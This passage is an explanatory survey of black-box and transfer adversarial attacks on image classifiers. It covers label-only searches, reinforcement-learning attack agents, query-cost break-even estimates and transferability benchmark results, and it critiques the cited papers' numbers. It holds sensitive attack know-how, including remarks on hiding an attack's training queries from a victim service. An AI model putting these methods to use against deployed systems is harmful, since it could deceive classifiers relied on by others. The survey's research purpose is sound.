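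When the model returns only labels, the attacker starts from a heavily altered image that fools the victim and restores as many values as possible. Pointwise does this greedily, returning a value to its original level and keeping it there if the image still fools the victim. Each query therefore tests whether one change is necessary, given the others that remain. A single pass over an ImageNet photograph, one value at a time, would take 150,528 queries.

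SparseEvo tests many restorations at once. Each candidate is a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which values stay altered. The attack combines and mutates masks, and discards any whose image no longer fools the victim. Zhou and colleagues ran SparseEvo and Pointwise on CIFAR-10 to compare them with their own attack, which uses reinforcement learning to plan restorations. With at most 1% of the values altered, or about 30, SparseEvo produced the chosen label on 25% of images and Pointwise on none. Finding the smallest set of changes is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently, so none of these attacks guarantees the best answer.

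### Which searches do researchers use now?

SimBA and Square Attack are still standard comparisons. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, tested both against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Square Attack succeeded on every image with an average of 147 queries, and SimBA on 99.8% with an average of 233. On Inception v3 at a budget of 0.05, Square Attack succeeded on 99.6% of images with an average of 221 queries, close to the 197 reported in 2019. SimBA succeeded on only 84.8% with an average of 1,567 queries. The ℓ∞ limit puts SimBA at a disadvantage, though, because Guo and colleagues designed it to keep the noise's ℓ2 length small.

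*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), which proposes a defence, treats score-based attacks as generally stronger. However, much of the recent work on new search methods is on attacks that use only labels, where there is more room to save queries. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) speeds up the search over directions that Opt introduced. It proposes two attacks: ARS-OPT, which uses only the victim's labels, and PARS-OPT, which also uses a surrogate model's gradient. The paper reports better query efficiency than 13 earlier methods in tests on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a CLIP-based model.

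*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) narrows the search by assuming that the best direction is close to the one FGSM would use, so the attacker has to find only a sign for each value. For targeted attacks, *GuidedRay* (2026) tries a diverse set of directions to find one that leads to the target class.

Other researchers have moved the search inside a diffusion model. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) shows why adding an older method there unchanged may not work. In a small artificial test, an attack that used NES to guide the generator fooled the victim model in only 10 of 100 runs, because each denoising step pulled the sample back towards its original class. The paper's guidance method, ATG, succeeded in all 100. For its comparisons on photographs, the paper adapted existing attacks to search inside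 the generator: HopSkipJump and six score-based attacks from the benchmark *BlackboxBench* (2023). HopSkipJump received the same 360 or 720 queries per image as the new attacks, but had no limit on how far it could move.

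## Can an agent trained by reinforcement learning on some images attack new ones?

An agent trained on some images can attack new ones, at least when the new images come from the same dataset and the victim classifier stays the same. Domico and colleagues found that their agents did about equally well on the images they were trained on and on images they had never seen. Under the same ℓ2 budget, their agent fooled the victim on three percentage points more images, on average, than Square Attack, which needs no training. The two methods used about the same number of queries per success, excluding the agent's training queries, which could run into the millions.

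### An attack as a sequence of decisions

SimBA and Square Attack propose changes at random and use nothing from one image when attacking the next. An agent could learn from thousands of images which changes tend to work and propose those first. To train such an agent, researchers describe the attack as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

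Domico and colleagues let their agent change five of an image's 3,072 values at each step, each by at most 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels. They kept the number of values small because an agent would struggle to learn a separate change for every one.

Their Max Loss agent has a fixed budget, an ℓ2 length of 0.3 in the main tests. Each step works as follows:

1. The agent receives the state (the current image, its true label and the victim's outputs) and proposes five changes.
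2. The attack adds them to the current image. If the total perturbation is now longer than 0.3, the attack shrinks it to that length.
3. The attack submits this candidate to the victim, which costs one query.
4. If the victim's confidence in the true label has fallen, the candidate becomes the current image. Otherwise the attack discards it.
5. The agent's reward is the fall in confidence, or zero for a discarded candidate.

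One attack on one image is an episode. It ends when the label changes or the agent reaches the maximum number of steps.

In the four-pixel example, cat starts 0.30 ahead of dog. Suppose the agent may change one pixel by 0.04 at each step. Lowering the first pixel cuts the lead to 0.22, which gives a reward of 0.08. Raising it would widen the lead to 0.38, so the attack would discard the candidate and the reward would be zero. Four helpful steps change the label to dog. Half of all possible proposals help, so random proposals need eight queries on average, while an agent that has learned the right direction for each pixel needs four.

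At most seven full-sized actions on different values fit within the budget of 0.3. Successful attacks took around 300 queries, so the agent probably spends most of an attack moving a fixed amount of noise around the image.

### What the rewards encourage

Let f(x) be the victim's confidence in the true label for image x. In the first version of their paper, Domico and colleagues defined f as the gap between the victim's output for the true label and its largest other output, or zero once another label is ahead. If x₀ is the original image and x_T the last one, the Max Loss agent's rewards add up to

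[f(x₀) − f(x₁)] + [f(x₁) − f(x₂)] + … = f(x₀) − f(x_T)

The terms in between cancel, so a slow attack gets the same total reward as a fast one. In the four-pixel example, the total is 0.30 whether the agent needs four queries or forty. Training favors faster attacks only because it discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps away by 0.99ᵏ. A reward 100 steps away therefore counts for about 37% of its value.

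The Min Norm agent has no fixed budget and instead pays a penalty when the perturbation gets longer. The penalty also enters the acceptance rule, so the attack keeps a candidate only if the fall in confidence outweighs the added length. A constant c sets the balance, but Domico and colleagues' formulas attach it to the confidence term in one place and to the distortion term in another. Their results fit the second version. When they raised c from 0.001 to 0.1, both the success rate and the perturbation length fell, as they would under a heavier penalty on distortion. On that reading, the reward for one step is

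[f(xₜ) − f(xₜ₊₁)] − c(‖xₜ₊₁ − x₀‖₂ − ‖xₜ − x₀‖₂)

and the undiscounted total is f(x₀) − f(x_T) − c‖x_T − x₀‖₂. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack makes a similar trade-off, but it searches for a suitable constant for each image. The Min Norm agent uses one value of c throughout, so its perturbations can grow long wherever extra length keeps lowering the victim's confidence.

### Training the policy

The policy is a neural network that takes the state and outputs a probability distribution over actions. Domico and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that repeats four steps:

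1. Run the current policy on training images and record every state, action and reward.
2. Use another network, the value network, to estimate how much reward to expect from each state. The difference between what an action led to and this estimate is the action's advantage, A.
3. Adjust the policy so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
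4. Discard the records and collect new ones with the updated policy.

PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, since a few lucky episodes could otherwise change it too much. Let ρ be an action's new probability divided by its old one. With the clipping range that Domico and colleagues used at the start of training, PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.9, 1.1) · A)

where clip replaces any ρ outside the range from 0.9 to 1.1 with the nearer limit. If an action had a positive advantage, making it more than 10% likelier brings no further gain. The range narrows to zero over the course of training.

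Domico and colleagues gave each agent 1,200 updates. They then froze the policy and used it to attack.

### Results on unseen images

The tests covered 5,000 unseen images from CIFAR-10 and 13,016 from SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The attacked models were ResNet-50, VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Each cell below gives the success rate and the average number of queries per successful attack. Square Attack and the Max Loss agent both had a budget of 0.30 and used nearly all of it. The last column gives the average length of the Min Norm agent's successful perturbations.

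| Dataset and victim | Square Attack | Max Loss agent | Min Norm agent | Min Norm length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 53%, 335 | 59%, 315 | 62%, 155 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 61%, 350 | 64%, 259 | 55%, 103 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 | 31%, 344 | 28%, 332 | 17%, 148 | 0.12 |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 | 48%, 263 | 45%, 285 | 53%, 249 | 0.36 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 48%, 273 | 60%, 255 | 65%, 186 | 0.42 |
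| SVHN, ViT-B/16 | 29%, 262 | 32%, 344 | 18%, 192 | 0.18 |

HopSkipJump and Bandits had lower success rates than Square Attack on all six tasks. HopSkipJump was at a disadvantage because it uses only labels, while the other attacks use scores.

Domico and colleagues' headline result, up to 17% more success with 31% fewer queries, comes from the Min Norm agent against VGG-16 on SVHN. Its success rate there was 17 points higher than Square Attack's, but its perturbations were also longer, averaging 0.42 against 0.30. Longer perturbations make the task easier, and in their tests the Max Loss agent's success rose steeply as its budget grew from 0.1 to 0.5. The Min Norm agent beat Square Attack's success rate only on the three tasks where its perturbations averaged more than 0.30, and it did worse on the other three.

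The Max Loss agent allows a fairer comparison with Square Attack. Its best result was against VGG-16 on SVHN, where it beat Square Attack by 12 points and used about 7% fewer queries. It was three points behind on two of the six tasks, including ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10. Its average lead over all six was three points, or about one point without the VGG-16 result on SVHN.

The best evidence for the Min Norm agent comes from CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, where the average length of its perturbations was close to Square Attack's and it needed only 103 queries per success, compared with 350. However, its success rate was six percentage points lower, and the average length excludes the images on which it failed.

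### How much did training help?

The Max Loss agent's success rate on unseen images stayed within four percentage points of its rate on the training images. This shows that the policy doesn't depend on having seen an image before. But it is weak evidence of learning, because the attack keeps only changes that help. An agent that proposed random changes would therefore be running a search much like SimBA, and would do equally well on training and unseen images.

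The change in the agents' performance during training is better evidence. The Max Loss agent's success rate rose by an average of 13.2% on VGG-16, 9.3% on ResNet-50 and 8.7% on ViT-B/16. Its queries per success fell by up to 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and 16.9% on SVHN. The Min Norm agent's success rate also rose, by 5.1% to 9.7% depending on the victim model, but it needed fewer queries only against VGG-16.

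The agent therefore learned something useful, but the acceptance rule probably accounts for much of its success. By the end of training, the Max Loss agent fooled VGG-16 on about 60% of images. Even if the 13.2% increase is in percentage points, the agent must have fooled VGG-16 on nearly half of images when training began.

Domico and colleagues tested each agent only on the victim it had trained against. They suggest that an attacker could adapt a trained policy to a new victim with fewer queries than training from scratch, but they leave this to future work.

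### Agents that choose from a list

There are more than two quadrillion ways to pick five values out of 3,072, even before deciding how much to change each one. Several other agents choose from a short list of actions instead, which makes a simpler method, Q-learning, practical. A network estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. Training pushes the estimates towards

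Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ the next state, γ the discount and the maximum covers every action a′ available in s′. Once the estimates are good, the agent simply takes the action with the highest value.

An early example is the agent in *Deep Q learning for fooling neural networks* (Kulkarni, 2018). It sees the image and the victim's class probabilities, and each action adds a fixed amount λ to one 2×2 block of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 256 such blocks, and an MNIST digit has 196. The agent can make up to 15 changes. It receives 10 points for changing the label, loses 1 if it runs out of changes, and loses 0.1 for each change along the way.

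Kulkarni trained the agent on 5,000 test images and attacked the other 5,000, with a policy that picked blocks at random for comparison.

| Dataset | λ | Trained agent | Random blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 52.9% | 0.6% |
| MNIST | 0.8 | 91.3% | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 21.0% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 53.2% | 16.6% |

The agent learned which parts of an image to change. For a handwritten 1, for example, it changed only blocks to the left of the stroke, after which the victim labelled the digit 7. But the random policy was a weak baseline because it kept every change, including those that raised the victim's confidence. A random search that discarded unhelpful changes, as SimBA does, would have been a harder test.

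### Adding noise and taking it away

An agent called RLAB, which researchers at Hewlett Packard Enterprise have developed since 2022, leaves the choice of location to a separate test. Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, in *Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning*, describe the 2023 version. At each step, the attack does the following:

1. Divide the image into patches of two by two pixels and measure how much adding a little Gaussian noise to each patch would change the probability of the true label. Do the same for removing noise that earlier steps added.
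2. Rank the patches by how much adding noise would help, and rank them again by how little removing it would hurt.
3. Let the agent choose a number N, up to 8.
4. Add noise to the top N + 1 patches on the first list and remove it from the top N patches on the second.

The reward is the shift in probability away from the true label, divided by the increase in the perturbation's ℓ2 length. Unlike SimBA, the agent can undo a step that later turns out to be poor. After the label changes, a clean-up stage removes any noise the attack doesn't need.

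*Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer version, which lets the agent choose the two numbers of patches separately and use blur, changes in brightness or dead pixels in place of noise. Against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it succeeded on every image within a limit of 3,500 queries. The reported average was 178 queries, with a mean ℓ2 length of 2.48. With dead pixels, the average fell to 75 queries, but the mean length rose to 13.58.

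The agent decides only how many patches to change, since the rankings already show which ones. Sarkar and colleagues compare different filters, patch sizes and noise levels, but their main results don't include a fixed rule, such as always adding noise to two patches and removing it from one. This makes it hard to tell how much of the success comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the rankings.

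### Changing a compressed image

*Query-Efficient Two-Phase Reinforcement Learning Framework for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Ma and Feng, 2025) presents QTRL, an attack that alters a compressed version of the image. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress an image and then rebuild it. The encoder reduces a CIFAR-10 image to 384 numbers and an MNIST digit to 20. Each action raises or lowers one of these numbers by a fixed amount, or leaves it unchanged. The decoder then turns the numbers back into an image for the victim to classify.

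The two phases of training use different rewards:

- In the first phase, the agent earns a reward when the highest probability of any wrong label exceeds its previous best, and a bonus when the label changes.
- The second phase adds a reward for staying similar to the original and a penalty for falling below a set level of similarity. The measure is SSIM, an index that compares brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images.

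Throughout training, the attack also stores images on which the agent did badly and returns to them later. Ma and Feng trained a separate network for each class, so attacking all of CIFAR-10 takes ten agents.

Most of the improvement in the second phase probably came from longer training. Against ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, the success rate rose from 95.9% after the first phase to 99.5% after the second, and the average number of queries fell from 11.41 to 4.65. But a control agent that Ma and Feng trained with only the first reward reached 99.0% with 5.06 queries.

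### Are the query counts comparable?

On CIFAR-10, the four agents report very different results:

| Agent | Victim | Success | Reported queries | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulkarni | small network | 21% to 53% | at most 15 | up to 15 blocks, changed by 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Sarkar and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 100% | 60 | mean ℓ2 length 1.3 |
| Ma and Feng | ResNet-32 | 99.5% | 4.65 | mean SSIM 0.765 |
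| Domico and colleagues, Max Loss | ResNet-50 | 59% | 315 | ℓ2 length at most 0.30 |

Much of the difference comes from the size of the change. Sarkar and colleagues' average perturbation is more than four times Domico and colleagues' budget. Kulkarni's perturbations can also exceed that budget. Adding 0.05 to all three colours in 15 different blocks gives a length of about 0.67, and adding 0.15 gives about 2.

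RLAB's figure also seems to be a count of steps rather than images submitted to the victim. A 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photograph contains 12,544 patches. To rank them, the attack needs the victim's response to noise in each patch separately, but the victim returns only one set of probabilities per image. If each patch requires its own image, 178 steps would require more than two million queries. On CIFAR-10, where an image has 256 patches, 60 steps would require about 15,000.

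Sarkar and colleagues describe the test as a "fully parallelized one-shot filter operation" that takes a few cycles on a graphics processor, so developers testing their own model need little computation to run it. Someone attacking a remote service would have to submit the images to it and could reach a query limit.

RLAB's targeted results also suggest that its query count may leave out the work of finding the right patches. Against Inception v3, RLAB reportedly needs 132 queries for an untargeted attack and 180 for a targeted one, a much smaller increase than Square Attack's, which goes from 352 to 1,112 in the same tables.

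QTRL's count of fewer than five queries may also be low partly because of its autoencoder, which doesn't rebuild images perfectly and so changes each picture before the agent acts. Some of these rebuilt pictures may fool the victim without any attack. Ma and Feng report the reconstruction error and show sample pictures, but they don't report the victim's accuracy on rebuilt images, which would show how often this happens. They also found that 99.3% of the images made against VGG-19 fooled ResNet-32, as one would expect if the changes made the pictures hard for any classifier.

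QTRL's changes to the images are also fairly large. On MNIST, its images had a mean SSIM of 0.703, compared with 0.998 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.440 for PGD. QTRL succeeded on every MNIST image, while Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 61.9%. But that attack reached 100% on MNIST in Carlini and Wagner's own tests, so it was probably run with weaker settings in this comparison.

The QTRL results are also weak evidence about whether a trained agent can attack new images. Ma and Feng tested the method on 1,000 MNIST test images and the full CIFAR-10 test set, but they don't state which images they used to train the agents.

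### When are the training queries repaid?

Ma and Feng give a formula for the number of images at which a trained agent becomes cheaper than an attack without training. If C is the cost of training in queries, and Q₀ and Q₁ are the average queries per image without and with training, then the agent breaks even after

N = C / (Q₀ − Q₁)

images. They define the training cost as computation, however, and give no figure for it. Their agents also query the victim at every step of training, so those queries belong in C as well.

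Domico and colleagues don't report a total either, but one can be estimated. Each step uses one query, and their first version used the software library Stable-Baselines3. According to *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*, the library multiplies the steps per copy of the environment by the number of copies to set how many steps it collects before each update. If that product were 2,048, a common setting, 1,200 updates would take about 2.5 million queries.

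If training takes that many queries, the Max Loss agent would need about 27,000 successful attacks on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10 images to break even with Square Attack, because it saves 91 queries per success. Against VGG-16 on SVHN, it saves only 18 queries per success and would need about 137,000. On the other two SVHN tasks, the agent uses more queries per success than Square Attack, so it would never break even on this measure. With 128 steps per update, both break-even numbers would be 16 times smaller.

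This calculation underestimates the agent's advantage because it ignores the queries spent on failed attacks. Suppose an attacker gives up on an image after 1,000 queries and wants as many successes as possible. Against VGG-16 on SVHN, Square Attack fails on 52% of images and the agent on 40%. Including failures, each success takes about 1,360 queries with Square Attack and 920 with the agent. The agent would then offset its 2.5 million training queries after about 5,700 successes. Training also produces some adversarial examples, which would lower that number further.

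Training Kulkarni's agent probably took far fewer queries than training RLAB. The agent makes at most 15 changes per image, so one pass over 5,000 training images takes at most 80,000 queries, including one for each original image. Sarkar and colleagues trained RLAB on 80% of the validation images, which is 40,000 for ImageNet. At 178 steps per image, a single pass would take about seven million steps, not counting the tests of individual patches.

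Domico and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide the training by querying the victim slowly, or could train against a surrogate. Training against a surrogate wouldn't require querying the victim, but it would help only if the policy also worked on the real victim, which they didn't test. Krone and colleagues' attack, RIBA, needs no advance training. It trains a new agent for each image and stops as soon as it finds a perturbation that works.

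## How often do examples made on one model fool another?

In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, examples made on a ResNet-50 fooled other undefended networks between 7.5% and more than 98% of the time, depending on the attack and the target network. It was much harder to make the target network output a chosen label. Most attacks caused few errors in an adversarially trained network beyond those it makes without an attack.

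Wang and colleagues ran more than a hundred attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Unless stated otherwise, the surrogate was a ResNet-50, and untargeted attacks took ten steps of 1.6 brightness levels. The other undefended networks were three convolutional networks, including VGG-16, and four vision transformers, including the original ViT. The benchmark also includes five defences.

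### Why can an attack overfit its surrogate?

Noise transfers to the extent that two networks respond to it in the same way. In the four-pixel example, the step (−, +, −, +) cuts cat's lead over dog by 8ε. If a second classifier gives cat the same lead but responds to the fourth pixel in the opposite way, the same step cuts the lead by only 4ε, so ε must be twice as large to erase it.

More generally, if all weights have the same magnitude and the two models agree on the sign of a share s of them, the noise affects the victim 2s − 1 times as much as the surrogate. An untargeted white-box attack on Inception v3 needed noise of about one brightness level, and the benchmark allows 16. Under these simplified assumptions, agreement on about 53% of the signs would be enough to fool the victim.

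Iterated attacks can transfer worse than single-step attacks, even when they fool the surrogate more often. I-FGSM fooled its surrogate on 99.6% of images, about twice as often as FGSM, but it fooled VGG-16 on only 36.5%, compared with FGSM's 54.6%. It also did worse than FGSM on the other six undefended networks.

One reason is overfitting. An attacker in effect trains the noise on one network, the surrogate, and tests it on another, the victim. Each further step fits the noise to finer details of the surrogate's loss, which the victim may not share. The other reason is the size of the noise. FGSM changes nearly every value by the full 16 levels, while I-FGSM changes a value that much only if all ten steps move it in the same direction.

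The remedies for poor transfer resemble those for overfitting. An attacker can smooth the optimisation, vary the input, or use more than one surrogate model, since the surrogates play the role of training examples.

### Smoothing the gradient

Momentum keeps a running total of past gradients and uses its sign for each step. The attack is called MI-FGSM:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇L(xₜ) / ‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

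Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values, so dividing by it gives each step's gradient the same overall size. The factor μ sets how quickly old gradients fade, and at the usual setting of 1 they don't fade at all. Suppose one pixel value has successive gradients of 3, −1, 2 and −1. I-FGSM moves it up, down, up and down, so it ends where it started. MI-FGSM follows the running totals, which are 3, 2, 4 and 3, so it moves the value up four times. Momentum raised success on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9%, and on ViT from 7.5% to 14.5%.

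An attacker can also average the gradients at several random points near the current image. VMI-FGSM combines this with momentum and reached success rates of 70.8% on VGG-16 and 31.9% on ViT. The idea is that a sharp peak in the surrogate's loss is unlikely to be in the same place in the victim's, but a broad plateau probably overlaps a region of high loss there. MEF searches for such plateaus directly by raising the loss at the lowest-loss nearby point it can find, and reached 95.3% and 68.4% on the same two models. Some theorists dispute that a flatter maximum improves transfer by itself.

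### Transforming the image

Instead of moving to nearby points, the attacker can transform the image before taking the gradient, and average over N transformed copies:

g = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(Tᵢ(x), y)

A network responds to a shrunken image of a dog somewhat as a different network would respond to the original, so each transformation acts as an extra surrogate that takes little compute. DIM, an early method of this kind, resizes the image at random and pads it back to a fixed size. BSR cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them. DeCoWA warps the image elastically.

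OPS, the most successful attack in the benchmark, combines transformations with random perturbations of the input. It fooled VGG-16 on 98.8% of images and ViT on 90.6%. Such attacks compute a gradient for every altered copy of the image, and Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report the amount of computation used, since many recent gains depend on it.

### Attacking features or changing the surrogate

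The final layers of two networks may differ more than their intermediate layers, so some attacks target intermediate features. FIA first estimates which features support the true label by averaging their gradients over randomly masked copies of the image. It then changes the image to suppress those features. FIA helped on VGG-16 but not on ViT. BFA, a later version, tries to separate features specific to the surrogate from those that other networks share, and it did much better on both.

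Another approach, the Skip Gradient Method (SGM), changes how the gradient passes through the surrogate. A residual block in a ResNet outputs its input plus a correction, x + r(x). SGM scales the correction's part of the gradient by a factor γ below 1, so back-propagation multiplies by 1 + γr′(x) instead of 1 + r′(x).

DRA retrains the surrogate so that its gradients point towards or away from what real photographs of a class look like. It fooled its own surrogate slightly less often than the other iterated attacks in the table did, but it fooled an adversarially trained network more often than they did.

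| Attack | What it changes | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | – | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 40.0% |
| I-FGSM | – | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| MI-FGSM | momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | nearby gradients | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% | 41.9% |
| MEF | nearby gradients | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 47.6% |
| DIM | image | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% | 41.4% |
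| BSR | image | 99.0% | 96.8% | 54.3% | 44.8% |
| L2T | image, learned | 99.5% | 95.1% | 63.2% | 48.6% |
| OPS | image | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% |
| FIA | features | 98.0% | 71.2% | 12.6% | 41.1% |
| BFA | features | 98.4% | 94.1% | 52.7% | 44.6% |
| SGM | surrogate | 100.0% | 73.2% | 18.9% | 41.3% |
| DRA | surrogate | 94.3% | 96.8% | 75.3% | 70.8% |

An attack's success rate on the surrogate is almost useless for predicting how well it transfers. I-FGSM and OPS differ by 0.2 points on the ResNet-50 surrogate but by 83 points on ViT.

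Newer attacks aren't always better. VMI-FGSM, from 2021, averaged 52.7% over all 13 networks and defences, including the surrogate, while several later gradient attacks, such as GNP and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged between 32% and 45%. Several newer transformation attacks also did worse than DEM, an early extension of DIM. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unfair comparisons, in which researchers left out strong earlier attacks or tested a transformation attack only against gradient attacks, which are usually weaker.

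Generators vary as much. The best, LTP, fooled VGG-16 on 99.8% of images and ViT on 53.5%, while another, FAP, managed 68.4% and 16.0%.

### Does learning the transformations help?

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability*, argue that the best transformation depends on the image and changes as the attack proceeds. With only five operations and ten steps, there are already about 9.8 million possible sequences. Their attack, L2T, uses a simple form of reinforcement learning to choose among 100 operations, such as particular rotations, crops and scalings:

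1. Draw ten transformations, each made of two operations, using a list of probabilities p.
2. Average the surrogate's gradients over the ten transformed images, and take a step with momentum.
3. Compute the surrogate's loss on each transformed image, and raise the probabilities of the operations that gave high losses.

If a transformation combines operations a and b, its probability is p_a · p_b. The update therefore adds ρ · L · p_b to p_a, where L is the loss on that transformed image and ρ is the learning rate. The reward comes only from the surrogate, so L2T never queries the victim. L2T starts learning from scratch for each image, unlike the agents trained on thousands of images. An earlier attack, AutoMA, used PPO to find a set of transformations in advance.

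In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, choosing transformations at random gave success rates between 43% and 65%, while learning which ones to choose (L2T) gave between 79% and 96%. L2T's success also rose with the number of transformed copies per step, averaging 75.7% with one copy and 91.1% with 20 for examples made on a ResNet-18. If the random version used fewer copies than L2T, the comparison overstates the value of learning.

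The benefit appears smaller in the benchmark, where L2T averaged 76.4%. That is only two points higher than DeCoWA and BSR, which don't learn their transformations, and 15 points lower than OPS.

### Do several surrogates work better than one?

The simplest ensemble attack averages the outputs or losses of several surrogate models and follows the gradient of the average. Noise that exploits a quirk of only one model has little effect on that average. Wang and colleagues tested this attack with four convolutional surrogates: ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3. Their published averages include these four, on which the attack almost always succeeds, so a fairer average covers only the nine target models that the attacker didn't use. On those nine, the plain ensemble had an average success rate of 52.2%, compared with 27.7% for MI-FGSM with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate.

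Researchers disagree about how to improve on a plain average. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) notes that some papers recommend more diverse surrogates, while others try to reduce the differences between the surrogates' gradients. It traces the disagreement to a trade-off between how strongly an attack fools the surrogates and how diverse they are. Both affect how well the attack transfers, but improving one may worsen the other.

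Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue for diversity among surrogate models in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*. Their attack, SMER, takes a small step against each surrogate separately, in random order. It also weights each surrogate and adjusts the weights by reinforcement learning, with the weighted ensemble's loss on the current image as the reward. After a round of steps, the attack uses the accumulated gradient to update the actual example.

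Tang and colleagues report that their attack, SMER, run with momentum and four convolutional surrogates, had an average success rate of 62.1% against three adversarially trained networks, compared with 44.0% for a plain ensemble. Against three robust vision transformers, SMER's rate was 64.6% and the plain ensemble's was 52.9%. But in the 2026 benchmark, SMER averaged 51.7% on the nine unseen victim models, half a percentage point below the plain ensemble. SVRE and AdaEA, two attacks that reduce the differences between surrogates, averaged 51.4% and 52.6%.

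SMER's formulas may explain why its learned weights add so little. Shifting weight towards a surrogate that is already fooled raises the ensemble's loss, so the reward favours surrogates that the attack has already fooled. The weights also have limited influence on the noise. Each small step uses one surrogate, and the momentum rule divides that surrogate's gradient by the gradient's size. A larger weight therefore can't increase the surrogate's contribution, and changes only how sharply softmax separates its classes.

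Wang and colleagues conclude that adaptive weighting beats a plain average, but their figures for unseen victims don't support this. The one clear improvement came from MBA, which draws many slightly different networks from a single fine-tuning run and averaged 63.0%. OPS reached 87.7% on the same nine victims with only one surrogate.

### Why do targeted examples transfer so much less?

For a targeted example, weakening the evidence for the true label isn't enough. It also has to give the victim enough evidence for one particular label to beat all the others. Wang and colleagues allowed 300 steps instead of ten for these attacks, and success rates still fell sharply:

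| Targeted attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SU | 100.0% | 6.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| BSR | 100.0% | 27.2% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| CFM | 99.1% | 54.2% | 21.6% | 0.2% |
| Everywhere | 99.8% | 64.2% | 23.0% | 0.2% |
| M3D (generator) | 88.5% | 89.2% | 32.5% | 0.2% |
| L2T | 100.0% | 80.5% | 41.5% | 0.2% |
| OPS | 84.4% | 19.7% | 13.0% | 45.2% |

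BSR fooled ViT on 54.3% of images when any wrong label counted, but on 4.4% when the label had to be the target. The plain ensemble of four networks produced the target label on less than 1% of images for every victim model outside the ensemble.

The better methods aim to create features of the target class that other networks will also recognise. Everywhere optimises many local regions of the image towards the target class, so that the victim model can detect that class whichever regions it relies on. CFM mixes features from ordinary photographs into the surrogate's layers during the attack, so the noise has to be effective despite them. Neither method matched L2T, although Zhu and colleagues designed it for untargeted attacks.

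L2T's results also show that generators don't have a general advantage in targeted transfer, since L2T, a per-image attack, outperformed all three generators in the benchmark on average. In Liu and colleagues' tests of their generator, by contrast, no per-image attack produced the target on more than 7% of images on an unseen network. Those tests used an Inception v3 surrogate, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

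The OPS figure of 45.2% against the adversarially trained network looks wrong. Every other targeted attack scored between 0% and 0.3% there, and OPS did much worse on the undefended VGG-16. Its scores against the defences may count any wrong label as a success, instead of only the target label.

### How much of the 40% is ordinary error?

For the weaker attacks, nearly all of the apparent success comes from images the network gets wrong without any attack. I-FGSM appears to succeed on 39.7% of images against the adversarially trained network, but that rate includes these errors.

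For this network, Wang and colleagues cite *Fast is better than free* (2020), which describes a form of adversarial training that takes little compute. Its two ImageNet networks correctly classify 60.90% and 55.45% of the unaltered images in the full validation set, so their error rates are 39.1% and 44.6%. The first network fits the benchmark better, since an error rate of 44.6% would exceed most of the attacks' scores. The benchmark's 1,000 images may be easier or harder than the full set.

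If the 39.1% of images that the network got wrong without an attack stayed wrong under attack, then I-FGSM fooled it on about 1% of the images it first got right. The share is about 2% for MI-FGSM, 16% for L2T, 36% for OPS and 52% for DRA. Small differences between error rates near 40% are therefore weak evidence of which attack is better.

*Fast is better than free* trained its ImageNet networks to resist noise within budgets of only 2/255 and 4/255. Yet noise made on an ordinary network mostly failed to fool them, even at four to eight times those budgets.

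### Does a defended surrogate work better against a defended victim?

The benchmark's attacks start from ordinary surrogates, but an attacker who expects a defended victim could use a defended surrogate instead. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested this with nine attacks, using 18 models as surrogates and 163 others as victims. The ℓ∞ budgets were 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

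They also report the victim models' error rates without an attack, so the error added by the attacks is easy to separate. The table gives the average over all nine attacks, in percentage points. The defended surrogate is the one with median robustness in white-box tests.

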